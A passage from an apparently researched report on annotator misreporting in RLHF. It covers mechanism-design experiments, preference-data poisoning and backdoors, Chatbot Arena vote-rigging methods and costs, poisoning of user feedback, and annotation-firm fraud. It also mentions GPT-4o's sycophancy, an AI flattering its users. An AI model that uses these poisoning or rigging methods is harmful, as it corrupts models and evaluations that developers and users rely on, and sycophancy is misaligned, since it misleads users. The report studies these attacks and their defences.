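where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two groups' true scores and $\beta$ is greater than 1. With $\beta = 2$, group 1 reports twice its own score minus the other group's, so it pretends to dislike whatever group 2 likes. If the groups are the same size and the provider doesn't rescale the reports, this lie cancels group 2's report completely, because the two add up to $2r_1$. A group of 3 facing a group of 7 needs a $\beta$ of about 3.3 to do the same, while a group of 7 facing a group of 3 needs only about 1.4.

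Without the charge, both lies gave group 1 a model it valued more. With the charge, group 1 paid more as it exaggerated more, and it was best off reporting honestly in every case.

The result with charges was nearly certain in advance. Sun and colleagues trained one model on each reward model, blended these into a small set of hybrids, and let the provider pick the best hybrid, rather than training a new model for every combination of reports. The provider can find the exact optimum in such a short list, so the proof that honesty is optimal applies. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when training stops short of the optimum or when the provider estimates the charge with an approximation that takes less compute. The result without charges is more informative, because it wasn't obvious that crude lies would benefit annotators when the provider had so few models to choose from.

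### What a lie costs the other groups

Sun and colleagues also simulated games with three groups, using scores from an earlier study of training with several rewards. In one game, a group of 4 cared about helpfulness, a group of 5 about harmlessness and a group of 3 about humor. Each member gave a model a value between 0 and 1, and only the first group misstated its size.

| Size that group 1 claims | Value of the model to group 1 | Value to group 1 after the charge | Value to all three groups |
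|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

If group 1 claims 6 members, nothing changes, because the provider still picks the same hybrid. If it claims 8, the provider switches to a model worth more than three times as much to group 1, and the total value falls by a third. The charge makes group 1 bear this whole loss, so its value after the charge and the total value both fall by 2.26. If it claims 12, the other two groups get nothing.

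Misreporting did far less damage when the honest result already favored the group that misreported. In a game with groups of 3, 2 and 1, group 1 got 2.66 out of a possible 3 when it reported honestly. Tripling its claimed size raised its result to 3.00 and lowered the total only from 3.08 to 3.00.

Sun and colleagues tested misreporting in an artificial game with five groups and ten possible outputs. Group 1 raised the score of its favourite output and lowered that of its least favourite by the same amount. The researchers varied this amount and averaged the results over 100,000 random draws.

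| Change in each score | Gain without a charge | Loss with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0087 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.0182 | 0.0056 |

A group that misreports its scores slightly loses almost nothing, because the loss shrinks much faster than the size of the misreport. Annotators similarly lose little by hedging under payment rules based on squared error.

### Weighting workers by accuracy

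Hao and Duan first tested their rule, which gives accurate annotators more influence, on summaries of Reddit posts. They generated both the annotators' preferences and the correct answers at random. In this simulation, their rule's average regret fell over time, while that of a plain average or a median did not. Because the correct answers were unrelated to the summaries, the simulation couldn't test whether the summaries improved.

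The 2026 extension, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, measured how well GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, could decide whether a radio channel was busy or idle. The data came from about 500,000 recorded WiFi transmissions and included estimates from several receivers of varying quality, which served as the workers. Training ran for 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples.

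The paper compared the rule with several others, including the median, Hedge and EM, which estimates each worker's reliability from how well their answers fit everyone else's and so rewards conformity. Suppose EM starts by assuming that each of five workers is right 70 percent of the time, and four of them answer "busy". If the fifth also answers "busy", EM estimates a 99 percent chance that the fifth worker is right. If the fifth answers "idle", EM estimates 7 percent, however good that worker's evidence.

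Hao and Duan's rule had the highest win rate throughout, and the median generally came second. The ranking held for several sizes of GPT-2 and for 5, 15 and 25 workers, though win rates fell slightly with more workers because the rule took longer to find the best ones. It also held when the platform heard from only one worker per round. The paper charts these win rates without stating their values.

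The measure can overstate the benefit of training, because it counts the test questions that the trained model answers correctly and the original GPT-2 gets wrong, but leaves out those that only the original gets right. A model that corrected 10 percent of the answers and made another 20 percent wrong would still score 10 percent.

The comparison also depends on how the simulated workers behave. The paper assumes that workers report honestly under its own rule and attributes the poor results of EM and Hedge to misreporting, but its description of the experiment doesn't specify the workers' false reports. If real workers answered honestly under every rule, the paper's rule might have a smaller advantage.

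### What the lottery over annotators would cost

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* treats real people's choices as truthful. The researchers fitted weights to each person's own comparisons and calculated how much welfare would be lost by using a random dictatorship, with each person equally likely to be chosen, instead of the best possible model. They again measured welfare relative to a coin toss.

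| Choices about | Comparisons per person | Accuracy of the fitted weights on new choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 57 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A margin of 0.66 means a split of 83 to 17, so the lottery gives the majority's answer 83 percent of the time. If that answer is also the better one for total welfare, the lottery loses 34 percent of the possible gain over a coin toss. The actual loss for kidney allocation was less than half of that, which suggests that people agreed more on the questions where more was at stake. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the other three datasets.

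The figure for trolley problems is probably too high. The fitted weights predicted new choices only slightly better than chance, and errors in the weights make people seem to disagree more than they do. The food donation result comes from only 19 people.

The paper attributes these limited losses to the worst case not arising in any of the four datasets. In that case, a few people with very strong preferences oppose a large majority that leans weakly the other way. Its absence is reassuring about these choices, but the data may be unable to show such a pattern, because someone with a desperate need and someone with a mild but firm taste can both choose the same answer every time. The kidney respondents also had nothing of their own at stake, since they were choosing between two described patients.

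The paper also tested a rule that maximizes total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. On the language model data, average welfare fell as the minimum rose, and most of the loss came from protecting a few people who would otherwise have fallen below it. The rule gives those people extra weight, so someone could gain influence by exaggerating how much an outcome would hurt them. The calculations don't measure this risk.

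### How few false labels can change a model

Researchers have measured how much preference data an attacker has to corrupt. Two early studies, *RLHFPoison* and *Best-of-Venom*, found that small changes to the labels could noticeably bias a reward model. *SAFER* (2025), which reviews this work, reports even smaller shares for attacks on trained models. In 2024, Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned only 0.5 percent of the preference data to plant backdoors, harmful behaviours triggered by a hidden cue, in models trained with direct preference optimization. The same year, Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3 percent of the labels, and standard defences did not stop them.

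If 1,000 annotators supply equal numbers of labels, 0.3 percent is the entire output of three people. Annotators who want to stay undetected would need many more accomplices. In the earlier example, the supporter of rent control gave 50 false labels out of 1,000, so it would take 60 such people to corrupt 0.3 percent of a million labels. An attacker who can alter any label in the dataset also has an advantage over annotators, who see only the pairs the developer assigns them.

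*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses what one flipped label does during training. Suppose the reward model currently gives output $a$ a probability $p$ of beating output $b$. A label for $a$ pushes the score gap up with strength $1-p$, and a label for $b$ pushes it down with strength $p$. Flipping the label therefore changes the push by

$$(1-p)+p = 1,$$

whatever the model currently predicts.

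In the simplest form of direct preference optimization, corrupted labels shift the language model directly, so the paper can prove guarantees about the final model. It can't do so when the developer trains a separate reward model, because the effect then also depends on the second stage of training, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, and false labels raise one answer's score by 0.1. The trained model then gives that answer 52.5 percent of the time with a KL penalty of strength 1, 73 percent with a strength of 0.1, and more than 99 percent with 0.02. A developer who knows what share of corrupted labels shifts the reward model therefore can't tell from that alone how far the trained model will move.

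The number of altered labels also doesn't reliably indicate the damage. *RLTHF* (2025), which studies how to combine AI labels with human ones, flipped every label that a model disagreed with in two standard datasets. This changed 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 20 percent in TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. Models trained on the flipped labels won 55.7 and 60.2 percent of comparisons, respectively, against the model before preference training, more than models trained on the original labels did. The researchers conclude that flipping corrected more errors than it introduced. But some of the flipped labels may have been honest minority opinions, and a win rate doesn't measure what a model lost by ignoring them.

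### Training methods that tolerate false labels

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, and the errors are random, the correction is simple. Suppose 73 percent of honest labels favour one answer and a quarter of all labels flip at random. The observed share falls to 61.5 percent, and the estimated score gap falls from 1 to 0.47. With a flip rate of $f$ and an observed share of $\hat p$, the developer recovers the honest share from

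$$p = \frac{\hat p - f}{1-2f}.$$

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested several training methods as the share of flipped labels rose. It measured how well each trained model distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones, and how often its answers to 1,000 test prompts beat those of the starting model. Direct preference optimization and the closely related SimPO deteriorated fastest. Three variants designed for noisy labels, ROPO, cDPO and rDPO, performed moderately well. The paper's own method, FA-DPO, performed consistently at every share and lost no performance when the labels were clean. It estimates the probability that each label is wrong from features of the example, such as response length. These estimates clearly separated the flipped labels from the others.

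FA-DPO suits careless annotators, whose mistakes often follow a pattern. If tired people tend to choose the longer answer, length helps predict which labels are wrong. An annotator who lies only on contested questions leaves a weaker pattern, because honest people also disagree on those questions.

Correcting for random errors can increase the effect of such a lie. In the rent-control example, false labels raised the share favouring rent control from 50 to 62.5 percent. If the developer assumes that 10 percent of labels are wrong at random and applies the formula, the estimate rises to 65.6 percent, further from the 50 percent that honest labels gave. The formula corrects for errors that shrink a majority, so it enlarges the observed majority even when false labels created it.

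Another approach is to filter out suspicious labels. *SAFER* lists several methods that use rules of thumb or compare several models, and proposes using interpretable features inside the reward model to decide which examples to clean. Unlike a strategyproof rule, these methods don't change an annotator's incentive to lie.

### What simulated annotators leave out

The simulated groups know more than most real annotators would. To exaggerate by Sun and colleagues' formula, a group needs the other group's complete reward model. In the three-group game, a group that claimed 6 members instead of 4 would have seen no benefit and might have given up, while one that claimed 8 would have tripled the value of its model. Real groups would have to work out how large a claim they need without running the game repeatedly. But the simulated groups tried only a few fixed lies, and a real group with time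 and money might find better ones.

The simulations also leave out the work of judging. Sun and colleagues' groups start with finished reward models, and the simulated workers in Hao and Duan's tests already have beliefs of a set accuracy, so nobody has to read two long answers or decide whether checking a fact is worth the time. A rule can perform perfectly in these tests and still collect useless labels if it gives people no reason to read the answers. The tests of robust training are more realistic because they let errors depend on features like length, but the researchers still set the error rate in advance. With real annotators, that rate would change with pay, fatigue and the chance of being checked.

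Researchers also choose the simulated annotators' goals. Each simulated group reports whatever gets it the highest score from one reward model. Real people often don't behave that way. Some tell the truth without any incentive, as most of the Halloween players on flat pay did, and ordinary averaging would work better with them than it does in these simulations. Others misreport even though honesty pays best, as many students in the urn experiment did, and strategyproof rules would work worse with them.

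## Evidence from annotation firms, crowd work and public voting

In the training experiments, researchers decided who lied and how. Evidence about what annotators, voters and users do on their own is patchier and falls into three grades. Measured evidence shows how often a behavior occurs, based on counts. Documented evidence shows that it occurred, through records or direct observation, but not how often. Allegations rest on unconfirmed accounts. The evidence is strongest for people who try to save effort or earn more, and weakest for people who steer a model on purpose.

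### Spam at a large annotation firm

The most detailed reports concern Scale AI, an annotation firm in which Meta bought a 49 percent stake for about \$14 billion in 2025. The magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a programme in which Scale's contractors trained Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured \$14 Billion Into* summarized the magazine's findings for the news site Futurism. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a critical essay on casilli.fr, describes a later investigation by the outlet Africa Uncensored.

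| Reported conduct | Basis | Grade | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors submitted gibberish, false information and AI-generated reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024 | Internal documents | Documented | Saving effort while collecting pay |
| Scale still paid many of them, and some came back after it caught them | Former contractors | Alleged | Pay |
| Contributors lacked the degrees that clients required, and nobody checked | A former contributor and a former reviewer | Alleged | Pay |
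| Thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle while others did the work for minimal pay | Africa Uncensored's investigation | Alleged | The firm's costs, not an annotator's choice |

A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed safeguards that removed spam "before anything goes to customers". Scale therefore doesn't seem to dispute that contractors submitted spam. The two sides disagree about how much of it reached Google, and neither gives an error rate for the delivered work.

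According to the same reporting, reviewers called queue managers approved contributors' submissions. One former queue manager said there weren't enough people to track down spammers, and that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on them. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect AI-generated text. Some guidelines called for rejecting or removing all contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

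If the former workers are right, contractors had little reason to take care, because checks were rare and losing an account mattered little to someone who could return. Banning a country solves neither problem, and it shuts out the careful workers who live there.

The documents show that some contractors submitted a chatbot's reasoning as their own, but not how many did. Even a modest share would matter for schemes that pay annotators by comparing their answers. Two people who put the same question to the same chatbot will usually agree, so annotators can use a chatbot as a low-effort shared signal, much as they can use the length of an answer.

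Scale's loss of clients is weak evidence about the quality of its data. Days after Meta invested in Scale, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with the firm, and Google also parted ways with Scale after the deal. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI was already winding the relationship down. Neither company publicly complained about spam in these reports, and both had an obvious reason to leave once a competitor owned about half of Scale.

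### Accounts that change hands

Scale also owns Outlier, a platform where people train AI models from home. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undated investigation by a non-profit that studies automated systems, applicants provide a name, an address, a confirmed phone number, and identity and tax documents. Outlier pays according to what is customary in each country, so an account registered in Canada or Germany earns far more for the same work than one registered in Kenya or India. This difference has created a black market.

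The reporters joined it under false names. In one messaging group of about 1,000 members, a man offered verified accounts for sale. The reporters paid another seller \$100 and received nothing. They then posed as an account owner offering 40 percent of the earnings to whoever did the work, and six people in Kenya answered. One said that a Canadian owner already gave him 50 percent, and another that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. This reporting documents the trade in accounts, but the workers' descriptions of how much labelling they do through it are allegations, supported in two cases by screenshots.

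Outlier didn't answer directly when AlgorithmWatch asked whether it could be certain that the people who sign up also do the work. It said every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it monitors behaviour in real time for fraud and deactivates suspicious accounts where necessary. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany said the company had begun to ban many more people.

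People who rent accounts do so for pay, which doesn't make their labels false. One worker told the reporters that poor work gets accounts suspended, which gives him a reason to be careful. But sharing the earnings weakens any bonus. If an account owner needs \$5 per correct gold answer to make careful work worthwhile, a worker with the same costs who keeps 40 percent needs a bonus of \$12.50. Renters may need less than this if the other work available to them pays less, because they give up less pay for each hour of careful work.

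The larger problem is that one person may control many accounts. Differential privacy and limits on labels per topic restrict only what each account can do. If a manager had 40 accounts and the developer had set the privacy parameter at 0.1 for each, the limit on what the manager could gain by lying would rise from 5 percent of the manager's stake in the model with one account to 96 percent with 40.

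### Labels that contradict themselves

The best-measured problem is inconsistent scoring by the same person, which involves no strategy. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person scored similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two were at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7 percent) in PluriHarms.

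The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs, but only 20 percent of all pairs were inconsistent, probably because a few people supplied many pairs and scored them consistently. Some of the differences in PluriHarms are legitimate, because in four of its seven pairs of prompts, one prompt deserved a higher harm score than the other. The prompts in the other three pairs had the same meaning in different words, and 16.7 percent of those comparisons were still more than 30 points apart.

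For PRISM, the researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to the same prompt and answer. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, as when one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. They attributed 14 to opinions formed on the spot and four to confusion or careless reading. This sorting depends on the researchers' own reading of each case, and a bored annotator could also score a greeting at random. However, the researchers note that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

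An annotator who wanted to steer a model would have no reason to contradict themselves like this, yet the errors lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the source of the 13-point difference in ratings mentioned earlier, the less consistent annotators judged prompts to be less harmful than the others did. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it in advance. A gap this large can therefore arise without anyone intending it, so the gap alone doesn't prove that there was a campaign to manipulate the ratings.

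### Votes on public leaderboards

Researchers have used real voting records from public leaderboards to study deliberate manipulation. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes, as RLHF does with labels. Voters aren't paid, but a high rank is good advertising for a developer. A rigged vote deliberately steers a ranking rather than a model's behaviour.

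*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attackers who recognize one model's answers 95 percent of the time and always vote for or against it.

| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Rigged votes | Queries the attacker must send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to fourth | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
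| Fifth to fourth | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The site draws each pair from more than a hundred models, so the target seldom appears and attackers need far more queries than votes. Moving a model one place within the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and six of the eight possible moves took fewer than 1,000. The number depends heavily on how close the neighbouring scores are.

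An attacker can waste fewer queries by also voting on pairs that don't include the target model. All the scores come from one joint fit, so a vote between two other models also shifts the target's position. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this property, as did the annotators who buried output A by voting for C over A. In its simulations, based on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank. That count includes votes between other models, so it should be compared with the tens of thousands of queries in the table, not with the table's rigged votes. But the method requires the attacker to recognize every model on the site.

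In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), rankings based on 55,000 votes changed substantially when attackers contributed 10 percent of the votes.

Chatbot Arena already had several defences when these studies began:

- Bot protection from the internet company Cloudflare
- Limits on how fast one visitor can vote
- Checks for malicious users
- A filter that discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name

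It then worked with researchers to add logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. Their paper, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimates that an attack on an undefended site would cost about \$440. Refusing to count repeated prompts would add about \$2.20 per query, bringing the cost of moving from second place to first to about \$99,000. This would do less to stop a model's own developer, who can recognize its answers most easily and has the clearest motive.

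The site can also look for unusual voting patterns. In the researchers' tests, this exposed attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but attackers who followed the public ranking on those votes looked like ordinary users. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed them too, but made the leaderboard less accurate. The test flags users whose votes would occur less than 1 percent of the time among honest users, so it would also flag about 1 percent of honest users.

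Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard, though attempts could have gone unnoticed. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* describes a test on October 13, 2024, that sent 100 automated queries to the live site and got past its bot detection.

New models' scores are probably the easiest to rig. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, and the site shows models with uncertain scores more often. Suppose a new model wins half of 900 honest votes against equally strong rivals, then receives 100 rigged votes in its favor. Its share of wins rises to 55 percent, which adds about 35 points to its score on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The same 100 votes would add less than one point to the score of a model with 47,703 honest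 votes.

Manipulation could also affect model training, because LMArena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models so they can improve the models. Its policy doesn't mention vote fraud.

### Ratings from ordinary users

Chatbot users can influence training more directly by rating answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much a malicious user could influence a model using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. They mixed false ratings with ordinary feedback, trained open models with about seven billion parameters on the mixture, and checked whether the models repeated the content that the false ratings had favoured.

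| What the false ratings favoured | Form of the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Multiple choice | 5% | 51% to 65% with 200 false ratings in 2,000 |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 34% | 81% with 200 in 2,000 |
| Insecure computer code | Open-ended | Not stated | 60% with 200 in 2,000 |
| An invented animal or false news | Open-ended | Not stated | No lasting effect with up to 2,000 in 5,000 |

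The number of false ratings mattered more than their share. In the financial news test, 100 false ratings had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73 percent of the time when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ratings. In a preliminary run on open-ended factual questions, it took 5,000 false ratings in a set of 10,000 for the model to give the false answer 16 percent of the time.

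Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do, such as writing insecure code, than to teach it a new fact. Political opinions may be more like insecure code in this respect, since a model has already read arguments on every side, but they didn't test this. Their main training method learns from single ratings. With direct preference optimization, they report effects of only 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open-ended ones.

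The experiments measured what simulated users could do to small models. They were not run on a deployed product, and companies may filter feedback in ways the experiments left out. The results are not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

*Users as Annotators* offers a way to filter user feedback without gold questions. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. If the two answers come from models of unequal strength, a user who reads them should choose the stronger model's answer more often than one who clicks at random. When attentive people choose the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ does so with probability

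$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

Attentiveness, $\eta$, runs from 0 for a user who guesses to 1 for a user who always reads. If $\mu$ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model 62 percent of the time, the estimate of $\eta$ is 0.5. The developer has to learn $\mu$ separately, for example from a few dozen expert labels. Otherwise, a user who picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time could be a careful user comparing similar models ($\mu = 0.6$, $\eta = 1$) or a careless user comparing very different ones ($\mu = 1$, $\eta = 0.2$).

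One study simulated 400 users with 50 labels each and trained a model on labels from the 80 percent who seemed most attentive. In four tests, this filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering didn't help when both answers in a comparison came from the same model, because careful and careless users looked alike.

A small gap between the models also makes the estimate imprecise. With $\mu = 0.74$ and 50 votes, chance typically moves a fully attentive user's estimate by about 0.26. Widening the gap until $\mu = 0.98$ reduces this to 0.04, but very weak answers can make the labels less useful for training.

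The method measures low effort, so it can miss steering. Suppose an attentive user votes honestly on 45 questions and always favours one side on five political ones, where the stronger model takes that side half the time. With $\mu = 0.74$, this user picks the stronger model 35.8 times on average, compared with 37 for an honest user. Their estimated attentiveness is about 0.9, which an honest user could easily get by chance. The filter can also exclude honest users who prefer the weaker model's style.

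### Has anyone steered a deployed model?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of annotators steering a deployed language model toward their own views. According to every report, the contractors at Scale and the people who rent Outlier accounts wanted money. The leaderboard attackers were researchers who reported their work to the site or published it.

User ratings may have come closest to shifting a deployed model in an unwanted direction. Hillel and colleagues mention OpenAI's account of sycophancy in GPT-4o, which became too eager to please its users in April 2025, as an example of the risks of learning from user feedback. But users who upvote flattering answers because they like them are reporting their preferences honestly, so an aggregation rule that rewards honesty would not have prevented the sycophancy.

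The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Spam at Scale became public because it was crude and because people inside the firm talked. Annotators who lie only on contested questions can pass gold questions, and they leave no gibberish for reviewers to notice. They would also do well on the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, so removing the least consistent annotators would increase the liars' share of the remaining labels.

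Unusual labelling is easier to detect in a group than in an individual, but the group's motive is no easier to identify. Suppose ten annotators each label 100 pairs on one topic and favour one side 65 percent of the time, while everyone else splits evenly. Chance would move the group's figure by only about 1.6 percentage points, so the developer could be confident that the group differs from the rest. The ten might be coordinating, or might share a region, a profession or a reading of the instructions.

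To tell these apart, the developer would need evidence from outside the labels, such as messages between the annotators, payments from an interested party, or signs that one person runs several of the accounts. An annotation firm can find that evidence more easily than its client can, and outsiders can see almost none of it.
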